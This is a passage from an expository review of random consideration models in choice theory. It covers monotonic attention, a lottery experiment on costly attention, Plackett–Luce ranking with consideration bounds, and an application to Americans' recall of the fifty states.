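Horan (2018), in *Random Consideration and Choice*, shows that a third option solves the problem, if attention still works as Manzini and Mariotti assume. Horan looks at the odds of choosing one option over another, which are the same whether or not anyone counts the empty-handed visits. Suppose that the shopper in the example likes z least:

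| On the shelf | Share of x | Share of y | Share of z | Odds of x over z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and z | 46% | – | 54% | 0.86 |
| x, y and z | 32% | 60% | 8% | 4.29 |

Adding y makes x five times as likely relative to z, so y must have taken sales from z but not from x, which means y ranks below x and above z. The odds of x over z without y are one fifth of the odds with it. This ratio is the chance of missing y, so the shopper considers y with probability 0.8. The odds within pairs then give the other two probabilities. Horan proves that choices from menus of two and three options are enough to find the whole ordering and every consideration probability.

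This success depends heavily on the model. Horan points out that in Echenique, Saito and Tserenjigmid's rival model of random consideration, the same change in odds would usually mean that z is best and x is worst. He also warns that inferences under other models may depend much more on data from the missing visits.

### A weaker assumption about random attention

Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *A Random Attention Model*, try to avoid relying on any one account of how attention works. They keep a fixed preference ordering and assume only *monotonic attention*: when an option leaves the menu, any consideration set that did not include it becomes more likely or stays equally likely. Writing μ(T | S) for the chance that a person considers exactly the set T when the menu is S,

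$$\mu(T \mid S) \le \mu(T \mid S \setminus \{b\}) \quad \text{whenever } b \notin T$$

Consideration sets are assumed to compete for attention, so a set can't become less likely when it has fewer competitors. Attention filters and independent consideration both satisfy this condition.

Under monotonic attention, we can infer a preference when removing one option makes another less popular. Suppose a shopper chooses a less often after b is removed. Each consideration set without b is now at least as likely as before, so she chooses a from those sets at least as often. Before the removal, she must therefore have sometimes chosen a while also considering b, which means she prefers a to b.

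Cattaneo and colleagues illustrate this with an online shopper who likes product c best, then a, then b. She searches on a laptop, a tablet, a phone and a second search engine, and each of them shows her a different part of the list. Her choices work out as follows:

| Product | From a, b and c | From a and b | From a and c | From b and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 85% | 15% | – |
| b | 15% | 15% | – | 30% |
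| c | 35% | – | 85% | 70% |

When b is removed, she chooses product a 15 percent of the time, down from 50 percent, mainly because the tablet shows two products at a time and lists c last. With b available she sees b and a, and with b gone she sees a and c. Monotonic attention correctly implies that she prefers a to b, but it implies nothing about where c ranks, so three of the six possible orderings remain.

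An analyst who wants a complete ranking could assume the *logit attention* model of Brady and Rehbeck, in which each possible consideration set arises with probability proportional to its weight. The model fits the table exactly and implies that the shopper prefers a to b and b to c. But c is her favourite product, so the model can fit the data exactly even though its assumption about attention is wrong.

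Cattaneo and colleagues turn their condition into a statistical test. Each possible preference ordering implies a set of inequalities, because removing a better option must not reduce how often people choose a worse one. The test keeps every ordering whose inequalities all hold in the observed choice frequencies, after allowing for sampling error. If no ordering remains, the test rejects the model.

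The drawback of the weaker assumption is that it often eliminates no ordering. It eliminates none for the shopper who buys x 30 percent of the time and y 56 percent, because removing either product never makes the other less popular. Her purchases also fit someone who prefers y and only ever notices one product at a time. With both on the shelf, this person notices only y on 56 percent of visits and only x on 30 percent, and when x is gone, she notices y on 80 percent. Manzini and Mariotti can rule this person out because they assume that her attention to y doesn't depend on x.

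The model also requires many choices by one person, or by people who share the same preferences. Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, extend it to groups whose tastes differ. They assume that attention is monotonic for people of each taste, and that the mix of tastes in the group stays the same whichever menu it faces. Together these assumptions rule out some patterns of choice, but either one alone fits any data, so they can't be tested separately.

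### An experiment with costly attention

*Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018) tested several of these models on 12,297 choices by 2,135 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Participants chose among up to five lotteries, such as an even chance of 50 tokens or nothing, or an even chance of 30 tokens or 10. The default option was 12 tokens for certain.

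The experimenters varied which lotteries were on the menu and how much effort it took to consider each one. Collectively, the participants faced all 31 menus that can be made from five lotteries. To find out a lottery's prizes, they had to work through a string of additions and subtractions of two-digit numbers. The string had length five at high difficulty, three at medium and one at low. Each participant's menus were the same at all three difficulties, but participants weren't told this. The default needed no arithmetic, and participants who skipped the task received it automatically.

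Aguiar and colleagues allowed tastes to differ between participants in every model. In the random utility model, people consider everything and differ only in their tastes. Another model was Manzini and Mariotti's independent consideration. In random categorisation, a person has some category of lotteries in mind and considers whichever of them the menu offers. The last was logit attention. The results at each cost were:

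| Model | High cost | Medium cost | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random utility | Not rejected | Rejected | Not rejected |
| Independent consideration | Not rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Random categorisation | Not rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Logit attention | Not rejected | Not rejected | Not rejected |

When Aguiar and colleagues pooled the three costs, they rejected random utility and could not reject logit attention. The published version, *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (Aguiar, Boccardi et al., 2023), reports the same two results. The random utility model failed at medium cost because adding a lottery to the menu sometimes made another lottery more popular, as in the attraction effect, and no mixture of fixed tastes can produce that.

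Random utility passes the test when the arithmetic is hard and when it is easy, but it gives misleading answers in those versions. Under this model, the experimenters could reject the hypothesis that participants had the same tastes in both, so an analyst who assumed full attention would conclude that longer sums had changed how people feel about risk. Under logit attention, the experimenters could not reject the hypothesis that tastes were the same at every level of difficulty, while consideration did change. We should expect this if the arithmetic affected only which lotteries people bothered to work out.

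The result is stronger evidence against full attention than for logit attention. With five lotteries, logit attention has a separate weight for each of the 32 possible consideration sets, including the empty one, while independent consideration has only five probabilities. This extra freedom makes logit attention harder to reject. The online shopper's case also shows that logit attention can fit the data perfectly and still imply the wrong preferences, although the experiment had a recorded default, which limits what the weights can be.

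The analysis assumes that people choose the default only when they have considered nothing else. A very cautious participant might evaluate a risky lottery, dislike it and choose the certain 12 tokens, and the analysis would count that as inattention. Aguiar and colleagues report evidence that their participants were not cautious enough for this to matter. The analysis also assumes that what people consider is independent of their tastes, which would be false if people who dislike risk were more willing to do the calculations.

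Assuming logit attention and a standard formula for attitudes to risk, Aguiar and colleagues estimate that, at high cost, incomplete consideration led about 24 percent of participants to make a worse choice than they could have, compared with 17 percent at medium cost and 4 percent at low cost. Some of these people may have considered the best lottery but got the sum wrong. The experiment can't distinguish that false belief about the lottery from never having looked at it.

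## What rankings reveal when some options were never considered

A library that always offers the same novels can't vary the selection to learn which ones readers consider, but it can ask readers for more than one title. Someone who names a favourite and a runner-up must have thought of both, and the order is evidence of which they like better. In *Bounding Consideration Probabilities in Consider-Then-Choose Ranking Models*, Aoki-Sherwood, Bregou and colleagues (2024) worked out how much can be learned from many such lists. The paper is an earlier version of *When the Universe is Too Big*.

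### A model of lists

Their model, *Plackett–Luce with consideration* (PL+C), has two stages. A person first considers each option i with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, as Manzini and Mariotti assume. The person then ranks k of the considered options by the Plackett–Luce rule. Everyone has the same utilities and consideration probabilities.

The data include only lists of exactly k items. Someone who considers fewer than k options leaves no list, or starts again with a new consideration set. The chance that a recorded list came from the consideration set C is therefore

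$$P(C) = \frac{1}{z} \prod_{i \in C} p_i \prod_{j \notin C} (1-p_j) \quad \text{if } |C| \ge k$$

and zero for any smaller set. Here z is the chance that a person considers at least k options, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a list r is the sum over all the sets that could have produced it:

$$P(r) = \sum_{C} P(C)\, P(r \mid C)$$

where P(r | C) is the Plackett–Luce probability.

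The app with two novels is the smallest interesting case, with lists of one item. Novels A and B have weights of 4 and 1, and consideration probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9. To get longer lists, suppose the library adds a novel D, with a weight of 2 and a consideration probability of 0.5, and asks readers for their top two. Now 45 percent of readers think of fewer than two novels and drop out. The others produce these lists:

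| First | Second | Share of lists |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 16.2% |
| B | A | 4.8% |
| A | D | 7.4% |
| D | A | 4.3% |
| B | D | 22.6% |
| D | B | 44.6% |

Novel A, the best of the three, is on 33 percent of the lists. D is on 79 percent, and B, the worst, is on 88 percent.

### Can the lists pin down attention?

A list of several items contains more information than a single choice, but Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues prove that even long lists don't always determine the consideration probabilities. For any number of options n and any list length k, there are cases in which different consideration probabilities produce exactly the same lists, even if the observer knows every utility.

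If k equals n, the proof is immediate. Only people who consider everything leave a list, so the lists contain no trace of how rare those people are. For shorter lists, the proof builds a special case with three kinds of option:

- k − 1 "excellent" options have infinite utility, and everyone considers them.
- n − k "good" options have a utility of 1, and people consider each with probability g.
- One "bad" option has a utility of minus infinity, and people consider it with probability b.

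The excellent options always fill every place except the last. A good option takes the last place if the person considered any of them. The bad option takes it only if the person considered the bad option and none of the good ones. All the lists that end with a good option are equally likely, and so are all the lists that end with the bad one. The data therefore boil down to a single number, the share s of lists that end with the bad option:

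$$s = \frac{b\,(1-g)^{n-k}}{1-(1-b)(1-g)^{n-k}}$$

The observer knows s and wants to infer both b and g, but different pairs of b and g can produce the same s. With four options and lists of two, for example, the bad option is last in 10 percent of lists both when g is 0.5 and b is 1/3 and when g is 0.2 and b is 1/16.

This proves that failures exist, but not that every case fails. The case it builds is also unusual because it uses infinite utilities, which remove nearly all the information that the order of a list would normally carry, whereas PL+C is defined for finite ones. Failures also occur with finite utilities when all the options are equally good and equally likely to be considered, but such exact ties are a special case too.

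For lists of one item the failure is general, and we can see this by counting. With n options, the data consist of n shares that add up to 1, which makes n − 1 independent numbers. There are n consideration probabilities to find. Whatever the utilities are, some different sets of probabilities must then produce the same shares. In the library with two novels, an observer who knows both weights still can't choose between these pairs, all of which give A 18 percent of the loans:

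| Readers consider A with probability | Readers consider B with probability |
|---|---|
| 0.022 | 0.1 |
| 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.223 | 1 |

The ratio between the two probabilities only varies from 0.217 to 0.223. If we know both the utilities and the loans, we can infer almost exactly how much less attention A gets relative to B, but almost nothing about how much attention either one gets.

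Longer lists change the count. With three novels and lists of two, there are five independent shares and only three unknowns. The count alone doesn't prove that the lists are enough to determine the unknowns, because the extra shares may repeat the same information, as they do in the special case above. But in the library with three novels the lists are enough, and a short calculation shows how.

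Among lists that contain both A and B, A comes first 80 percent of the time if readers considered only those two options, but 67 percent of the time if they also considered D. The share is lower with D because when A comes first, D often takes second place and leaves B off the list, whereas when B comes first, A usually beats D to second place. In the table, A leads in 77 percent of the lists with both, so seven-ninths of these lists must come from readers who considered only A and B, and two-ninths from readers who considered all three.

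Readers who consider all three novels list A and B two times in seven, so there must be 3.5 times as many of these readers as there are A and B lists from them. That equals the number of readers who considered only A and B. The two groups differ only in whether they considered D, so readers must consider D half the time, which is correct. Applying the same reasoning to the other pairs gives the right probabilities for A and B.

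So lists of two do identify the consideration probabilities of three options if their utilities are known, finite and unequal. The proof by Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues leaves open which larger cases this also holds for. In practice, small errors can change the estimates substantially. If A had led in 78 percent of the lists instead of 77, the estimate for D would have been 0.38 instead of 0.5. Ten thousand lists would include about 2,100 with both A and B, so the sampling error in A's percentage would be nearly two points either way. A small mistake in the assumed utilities would distort the estimate similarly. Bounds that depend less on exact values are therefore useful even where exact answers exist in principle.

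### Lists that contain both options

Among the lists that contain both A and B, A ranks ahead of B in 77 percent. A ranks ahead of D in 63 percent of the lists they share, and D ranks ahead of B in 66 percent of theirs. These comparisons give the true order of the utilities, which is A, D, B. Counting appearances in the table would instead put B first and A last.

Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues prove that if i ranks above j in more than half of the lists that contain both, then i has the higher utility, whatever the consideration probabilities are.

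The reason is that swapping i and j in any list that contains both leaves the product of the numerators in the Plackett–Luce formula unchanged. But if the better item comes earlier, its larger weight leaves the pool sooner, so the denominators between the two positions are smaller and the list is more probable. This holds for every consideration set that includes both items, and therefore for any mixture of such sets. If A is better than B, inattention can keep A off most lists, but it can't make A rank below B more often than above it on the lists where both appear.

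In the library with two novels, only the 18 percent of readers who consider both would answer a request for a full ranking, and they would put A first 80 percent of the time. In PL+C, these readers have the same utilities as everyone else, so it doesn't matter that the group is small.

The result reliably shows which item people prefer, but not by how much. The weights imply that readers who compare A and B directly prefer A by 4 to 1. In the lists of two novels chosen from three, A leads B by only 3.4 to 1, and that ratio would fall to 2 to 1 if every reader considered D. An item that people seldom list will rarely appear in a list with any particular other item, so with a large menu some of these comparisons may rest on a handful of people.

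### When the better option appears less often

Once we know that A is better than B, we can infer that readers consider A less often, because it appears on fewer lists. If they considered the two equally often, A would appear on more lists than B.

Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues also work out how much less. Their result uses the odds that people consider an option, $o_i = p_i/(1-p_i)$. Suppose i has a higher utility than j, but i appears in the top ℓ places only c times as often as j, where c is at most 1. The odds for i are then at most c times the odds for j:

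$$o_i \le c\,o_j$$ The list places can be counted in any way that helps, so an observer can try the first place, the top two and so on, and keep the strongest result.

The proof removes, step by step, everything that could favour i:

1. Some lists have both i and j in the top ℓ places. They add the same amount to both counts, so after removing them, i still appears at most c times as often as j.
2. Some of the remaining lists come from people who considered both. Among these people, the better item i gets into the top places without j more often than j does without i. Removing their lists therefore costs i more than j, and i's count is still at most c times j's.
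3. What remains comes from people who considered exactly one of the two. Pair each consideration set that includes i with the set that has j in its place and is otherwise the same. Item i does better in its set than j does in the matching one, because i has the larger weight. If i still appears less often, the sets with i must be rarer.
4. Under independent consideration, replacing i with j multiplies the probability of any such set by the odds for j divided by the odds for i. Comparing the two groups gives the inequality.

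In the library with two novels, c is 0.164/0.756, or about 0.217. If readers consider B with probability 0.9, the odds for B are 9. The odds for A are then at most 0.217 × 9 = 1.95, so readers consider A with probability at most 0.66. The true value is 0.2, so the bound is valid but loose.

The bound is loose because step 2 of the proof drops the loans of A by readers who considered both novels. A is borrowed by 16.4 percent of all readers, and 14.4 percent of all readers borrow it after considering both. Dropping their loans leaves 2 percent for A and 72 percent for B, a ratio of 1 to 36, which is the true ratio of the odds. The observer can't see that ratio in the log.

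The theorem needs only the order of the utilities, which can be inferred from lists of two or more options. In the library with three novels, the table of lists is enough to show that A is better than B, because A ranks higher on lists that include both, and that readers consider A less often, because A appears on only 37 percent as many lists as B. There is no need to change the menu or measure utilities separately.

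When the better option also appears more often, we can't draw a conclusion. It may appear more often because people consider it more, or only because they like it more.

### Bounds for one option at a time

We can't learn much from a relative bound about how often people consider A unless we know how often they consider B. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues therefore also derive absolute bounds, which require known utilities and an assumption about how many options people consider on average.

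The share of lists that contain an option can exceed the share of people who considered it, so it is not a valid lower bound. People must have considered whatever they list, but those who left no list considered fewer options. In the extreme case, the library asks readers to rank both of two novels, and every list it receives contains A, although only a fifth of readers consider A.

The share of lists becomes usable if few people drop out. Suppose that people consider on average at least α times as many options as the list has places, with α greater than 1. A standard inequality for sums of independent events, the Chernoff bound, then limits the chance that someone considers k options or fewer to

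$$\varepsilon = \left(\alpha e^{1-\alpha}\right)^k$$

At least a fraction 1 − ε of people therefore leave a list, and the lower bound is

$$p_i \ge (1-\varepsilon) \times P(i \text{ is on the list})$$

For an upper bound, imagine that everyone considered every option except perhaps i. Then i would come first with probability $p_i$ times its share of the total weight on the menu. Since i could not face stiffer competition than this, it should come first at least as often in the real data. Rearranging gives

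$$p_i \le P(i \text{ comes first}) \times \frac{\sum_j e^{u_j}}{e^{u_i}}$$

In the library with two novels, A has 80 percent of the total weight and 17.8 percent of the recorded loans, so the probability that a reader considers A is at most 0.178/0.8 = 0.223. This bound is far tighter than the relative bound of 0.66 because it uses the size of the utilities, not just their order. It is also the best possible bound, since 0.223 is the correct value if everyone considers B.

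Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues were surprised to find that more competition can help an option, contrary to what the argument assumes. Suppose readers must list two of three novels, which are a classic, an equally good rival and a dud that always loses to the other two. Everyone considers the classic, but only 2 percent consider the rival. If nobody considers the dud, only readers who consider the rival can complete a list, so the data leave out everyone else, and the classic comes first on half of the lists. If everyone considers the dud, the other 98 percent can complete a list too. They put the classic first and the dud second, which raises the classic's share of first places to 99 percent.

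This can happen only when some consideration sets have exactly k items. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues show that such sets are rare if people consider many options, and they allow for them by adding kε/(1 − ε) to the rate of first places. For lists of three, the average number of options that people consider affects the two bounds as follows:

| Average number considered, at least | Lower bound, as a share of the listing rate | Added to the first-place rate in the upper bound |
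|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 25% | 9.15 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.99 |
| 9 | 93% | 0.22 |
| 15 | 99.9% | 0.002 |

The correction makes a large difference for an option that has 5 percent of the total weight and comes first on 1 percent of lists. If people consider at least 15 options on average, the probability that they consider this one is at most about 0.25. If we know only that they consider at least nine on average, the formula gives an upper bound of 4.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

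The upper bound holds without the correction, by a more direct argument. In any consideration set that includes i, i's share of the weight is at least as large as its share in the whole menu. Leaving out people with short consideration sets can only increase the proportion who considered i, because considering i makes a set longer. So i must come first at least as often as $p_i$ times its share in the whole menu, however many options people consider. For example, the classic's share of first places rises from 50 to 99 percent when everyone considers the dud, but falls back only to 50 percent once everyone considers the rival as well. The lower bound does need the assumption about average numbers, as the example of the library that asks for a ranking of two novels out of two shows.

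### Passing bounds from one option to another

Since the relative bounds connect pairs of options, a bound on one option can tighten the bound on another. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues draw a graph with an arrow from i to j whenever i has the higher utility but j appears more often in the top ℓ places, for some ℓ. Every arrow runs from a higher-utility option to a lower-utility one, so the arrows can't form a loop, and an algorithm can update all the bounds in one pass.

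If $b_i$ is a lower bound for i and $B_j$ is an upper bound for j, an arrow from i to j gives

$$p_j \ge \frac{b_i}{b_i + c\,(1-b_i)} \qquad\qquad p_i \le \frac{c\,B_j}{1 - B_j + c\,B_j}$$

Suppose at most half of readers consider some novel, so its odds of being considered are at most 1. A better novel that appears 0.3 times as often has odds of at most 0.3, so the probability that a reader considers it is at most 0.23. If the better novel already had a tighter bound, the algorithm would keep that one and use it to bound the next novel.

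Passing lower bounds from one option to another helps less. Suppose one novel appears on 30 percent of lists, a worse one appears on 60 percent, and almost nobody drops out. The first novel's lower bound of 0.30 implies a lower bound of 0.46 for the second, but the second already has a lower bound of 0.60 from its own appearances. A starting lower bound never improves when c comes from appearances anywhere on the list, so any gain has to come from how often the options rank first or in the first few places.

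These bounds use simple counts, so an observer can calculate them quickly even for a large menu. Fitting the full model is harder because the probability of one list is a sum over every consideration set that could have produced it. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues give two ways to approximate this sum. The first samples consideration sets at random, and about 22,000 samples bring the estimate within 0.01 of the true probability with 97.5 percent confidence. But fifty options allow 117,600 lists of three, so most lists have probabilities far smaller than 0.01. The second groups sets with similar total weights and limits the error to a percentage of the true probability, which is more useful for rare lists.

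Sampling error in the counts can reverse which of two options seems better or more common. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues suggest using confidence intervals for the counts and drawing arrows only where the reversal between utility and number of appearances is statistically significant.

### What short lists would add

PL+C loses a good deal of information by discarding anyone who can't fill k places. Suppose readers of A and B could list one novel or two, and always listed every novel they considered. Then 2 percent would list only A, 72 percent only B and 18 percent both. Readers who list both make up 18/(18 + 72) of those who list B, which gives the correct probability of 0.2 for considering A. They make up 18/(18 + 2) of those who list A, which gives the correct 0.9 for B. The library wouldn't need to count the readers who listed nothing.

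People also stop ranking options for reasons other than running out of ones they know. *Statistical Models of Top-k Partial Orders* (Awadelkarim and Ugander, 2024) studies lists from school applications and ranked-choice elections in San Francisco. About 11 percent of households in the school system get none of the schools they list, even though a longer list could only have improved their chances of a place. These households may have run out of schools they knew, but they may also have misunderstood the system, overestimated their chances or found it too much effort to search for more schools.

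Awadelkarim and Ugander model a list's length and order together. In one group of models, stopping is an extra option that competes with the remaining schools at each step. The version that best fitted its training lists let the schools' utilities change with position on the list. This shows that length and order are worth modelling together, but a utility for stopping doesn't distinguish a parent who knows of no more schools from one who dislikes the rest.

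### Options that come to mind together

PL+C assumes that considering one option makes a person neither more nor less likely to consider another. This is doubtful for books on the same shelf or states in the same region. In the lottery experiment that required arithmetic, the test rejected independent consideration at two of the three difficulty levels.

The relative bound can fail when readers consider two books alongside different alternatives. In a library with two shelves, 60 percent of readers visit a shelf that holds novel A and a bestseller with a weight of 100. The others visit a shelf that holds only B. As before, A has a weight of 4 and B has a weight of 1. Readers at the first shelf nearly always take the bestseller, so only 2.3 percent of all readers borrow A, while 40 percent borrow B. A is better than B and is borrowed 0.058 times as often, so the relative bound implies that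 at most 4 percent of readers consider A, when 60 percent actually do. The bound fails because readers always consider A alongside the bestseller and never consider B alongside it, so the matching of consideration sets used in the proof does not hold.

The upper bound based on first places still holds in this library, because for single choices it doesn't depend on independence. It is 0.61, just above the true value. The comparison of lists that contain both options doesn't depend on independence either, because its proof applies to each consideration set separately. But that comparison wouldn't help here, because no reader considers both A and B.

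### When taste decides what comes to mind

The comparison of shared lists depends on everyone having the same utilities, or at least on tastes being unrelated to attention. Suppose a fifth of the readers in another library are fans of A's author. They always think of A, and they prefer it to B by 4 to 1. The other four-fifths never think of A, but would prefer B by 4 to 1 if they compared them. Readers in both groups consider B with probability 0.9.

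In this library, 2 percent of readers consider only A, 72 percent consider only B and 18 percent consider both, as in the original. The loans, the lists and even a perfect record of what each reader considered would be the same. Readers who list both novels put A first 80 percent of the time, because they are all fans. But if a librarian handed both novels to every reader, only 32 percent would choose A.

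There are good reasons to expect this kind of link. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) notes that traits the researcher can't observe, such as a shortage of cash, may determine both what people prefer and what they pay attention to. Friends could also affect both, since someone who raves about a novel may make others think of it and want it. Kashaev, Lazzati and Xiao (2026), in *Peer Effects in Consideration and Preferences*, allow peers to influence preferences, consideration or both, and give conditions under which a sequence of choices can separate these effects, but a single batch of lists contains no such sequence.

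Tastes do differ in some real rankings. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of research on school choice, reports that richer families give more weight to test scores, while poorer and minority families weigh academic quality against having classmates of the same race. It also raises the question of how much of the pattern in applications reflects preferences and how much reflects differences in what families know. If families look up only the schools that seem likely to suit them, the families who list a given pair of schools are not a random sample.

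Weighting the data doesn't remove this problem. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) assumes that a comparison enters the data only if a person considered both items, and that the probability of this is the product of the probabilities of considering each item. It then weights each comparison by the inverse of that probability. In the library with fans, readers consider both novels with probability 0.18, so each comparison of A and B would count about 5.6 times. That would make up for the small number of comparisons, but they would still all come from fans, and A would still win 80 percent of them.

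Chen and colleagues' method lets tastes vary between customers, and it predicted purchases from an online wine shop better than a list of the most popular wines did. However, it treated every type of wine a customer had bought as preferred to every type they hadn't, so a customer who had never noticed Portuguese reds would count as having rejected them. Better predictions don't show that the method has separated taste from attention, because both affect what people buy.

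A researcher can instead model the link between tastes and attention. The model in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) allows people who dislike risk to pay more attention to safe options and less to risky ones. It can recover tastes, but only by assuming that attention shifts in a particular, proportional way.

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) allows any link between taste and attention. It assumes only that everyone considers at least a known number of options, which must be two or more. If everyone considers at least two of three novels, nobody will choose their least favourite, so if 27 percent of readers choose B, at most 73 percent can like it least. Conclusions like this are safe, but they can rule out little. With 50 novels and at least 15 considered, a reader's choice could be anything in their top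 36.

Such bounds can still be informative when the researcher adds a model of tastes. Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to households' choices of car insurance deductibles, the part of a claim that households pay themselves. They found that the choices of more than three in four households could be explained only if those households had a limited set of options. Inattention was not necessarily the cause, since some households may have received quotes for only some of the deductibles.

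Without any restriction on tastes, we can't tell from the data whether people dislike an option or overlook it. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, prove this for people whose consideration sets stay the same when prices change. For each person, they keep the order of the considered options and assign every other option a lower utility. Someone who has these new tastes and considers everything will make the same choices as the original person at every price. The same construction works for lists, provided that each person considers at least k options. In the original library, a reader who overlooks A becomes a reader who always ranks it last. PL+C can distinguish these readers only because it assumes that the first shares the tastes of the people who did consider A.

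The distinction doesn't always matter. Bhattacharya and Martin show that an economist can calculate how much a tax on cars would hurt buyers without knowing whether a model sells badly because people dislike it or have never heard of it, as long as the tax doesn't change which cars people consider. The distinction does matter to a librarian deciding whether to put A in the window.

They also describe evidence that could separate the two. If a subsidy for an option grows until everyone who considers the option would take it, the share of people who take it will level off at its consideration probability. If a library paid readers more and more to borrow A, loans would stop rising at 20 percent of readers. This requires that a large enough payment would persuade anyone who considers A to borrow it, and that the payment doesn't make more people notice A.

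## A test on Americans' rankings of the fifty states

To calculate absolute limits on how often people consider an option, an observer needs utilities from a source other than the lists. The survey about American history provides them, because Putnam and colleagues asked its 2,898 participants about the importance of the states in two ways. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues used the answers to one question to interpret the answers to the other.

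### Ten states on the page, three from memory

For the ratings question, each participant saw ten randomly drawn states and estimated what percentage of US history each state had contributed. For the recall question, participants named the top three states from memory.

The ratings question fixes the consideration set, because participants can't overlook a state they have to rate. States were assigned to participants at random, which also prevents the problem in the library example, where only one author's fans ever compared two novels. If everyone answered, about 580 people rated each state, and about 106 rated both states in any given pair.

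Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues sorted each participant's ten percentages into a ranking and fitted the ordinary Plackett–Luce model, with no consideration stage. The utilities therefore represent how much people think a state contributed, not how much they like it. They then assumed the same utilities apply to the recall question, where the consideration set can vary. If people rate a state highly when they see its name but seldom list it from memory, the model attributes the difference to attention.

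### What the bounds showed

Many pairs of states switched order between the two questions. When people saw the names, they rated New York and Pennsylvania above Virginia, and Virginia above Massachusetts. When they listed states from memory, they named Massachusetts more often than Virginia, and Virginia more often than New York or Pennsylvania, by at least one way of counting (first places, top two or all three). The relative bound implies that people consider Massachusetts more often than the other three states.

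To get absolute bounds on the probability that people consider each state, Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues assumed that people consider at least 15 states on average. That probability is then between 0.59 and 1 for Massachusetts and Virginia, and at most 0.11 for Missouri. Most states have an upper bound below 0.30 to 0.40.

The upper bounds are more informative than the lower bounds. Before any tightening, each lower bound is 99.9 percent of the share of lists that include the state, so it mostly reflects the fact that people who listed a state had thought of it. If Missouri's upper bound is right, nearly nine in ten participants left the state out without comparing it with the others, which fits its anecdotal reputation as a state people forget.

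Seven of the eight states with the highest lower bounds are easy to explain. Massachusetts, Virginia, New York, Pennsylvania and Delaware were among the original colonies, and California and Texas have the largest populations. The eighth is Washington, and Putnam and colleagues suggested that participants had confused it with Washington, D.C.

Washington University in St. Louis' *Narcissistic Index by State* provides some further evidence that people may have confused Washington state with the capital. It maps the gap between residents' and outsiders' ratings of each state. The only negative gap, of one percentage point, appears to belong to Washington, whose residents are least likely to mix up the two. With so few residents per state, though, a gap of −1 is hard to tell from the gap of 1 in Iowa or Kentucky. If people did mean the capital, the lists and the ratings may not be about the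 same place, and a high consideration probability for Washington would be little evidence about the state.

### If people think of fewer than fifteen states

Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues chose the average of 15 for demonstration and do not claim that it is accurate. It is high compared with the two to seven brands that shoppers consider in most of Hauser and Wernerfelt's product categories. Naming states is a different task, and someone who starts with the original colonies may quickly name a dozen. Still, an average of six is at least as plausible as an average of 15.

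The next calculations are not in the paper. They put other averages into its formulas, for a state whose lower bound was 0.59 and for a state of average weight, meaning one fiftieth of the total:

| Average number considered, at least | People who think of fewer than three, at most | Lower bound that was 0.59 | Correction added to the upper bound, average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.08% | 0.59 | 0.12 |
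| 12 | 0.8% | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 7% | 0.55 | 11 |
| 6 | 40% | 0.36 | 99 |

The last column is the correction for consideration sets of exactly three states, multiplied by 50 because a state of average weight has a fiftieth of the total. Even at an average of 15, the correction adds 0.12 to the initial upper bound, or 0.23 for a state with half the average weight. Missouri's upper bound of 0.11 is below 0.12, so either Missouri has more than the average weight or its bound comes from a comparison with another state. At an average of 12, the correction alone exceeds 1, so the formula gives no information about a state of average weight.

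The published upper bounds would mostly disappear if people thought of an average of 12 states instead of 15. This is a weakness of the formula more than of the data, because the upper bound also holds without the correction, whatever the average is.

The lower bound also holds up better than it appears to in the table, because the Chernoff bound behind it is crude. If people consider each state independently, as the model assumes, the share who think of fewer than three states, and so drop out, is largest when all fifty are equally likely to come to mind. If people think of six states on average, that share would be about 5 percent, compared with 40 percent in the table, and the lower bound would fall only from 0.59 to 0.56. With an average of four states, it would fall to 0.46.

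Upper bounds that don't rely on the assumption can test it. The fifty consideration probabilities add up to the average number of states that people consider. If that average is 15, the fifty upper bounds must add up to at least 15, so they must average at least 0.30. A smaller total would show that people consider fewer than 15 states on average.

Without the correction, however, the upper bound for many states depends on only a few people. With about 2,900 lists, one more person putting an average-weight state first raises its bound by 0.017. A state that nobody put first would get an upper bound of zero, even if some people had put it second. But at 95 percent confidence, zero first places in 2,900 lists is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1 percent, so the bound for such a state should be about 0.05.

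### When people answer one question more decisively

The assumption of shared utilities is harder to repair. It requires the differences in utility to have the same size, as well as the same order, in both questions. There is reason to doubt this, because the ratings may contain more random error than the choice of a top three, and more random error means smaller differences in utility. A participant may know very little about several of the ten states on the page and will then partly guess their percentages. Percentages can also tie, and sorting then has to put the tied states in some order.

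An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the ratings give ten leading states a weight of 4 each and the other forty a weight of 1 each, for a total of 80. Suppose also that when people name their top three, they consider all fifty states but are more decisive, so every difference in utility doubles. The leading states now have a weight of 16 each, the total is 200, and each ordinary state comes first on 0.5 percent of lists. An analyst who uses the weights from the ratings would calculate an upper bound of 0.005 × 80 = 0.40 for each ordinary state, even though everyone considered it. If the differences triple instead, the bound is 0.12.

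Those two figures are close to the upper bounds that Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues found for most states and for Missouri. So the low upper bounds alone can't rule out that people considered every state, though that is hard to believe of anyone answering a survey from memory. One way to find out would be to give some participants a printed list of all fifty states and ask them for their top three.

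This objection does not affect the relative bounds, because they use only the order of the utilities. Even if people were twice as decisive in the recall question, the bounds would still imply that they consider Massachusetts more often than Virginia.

### Home states

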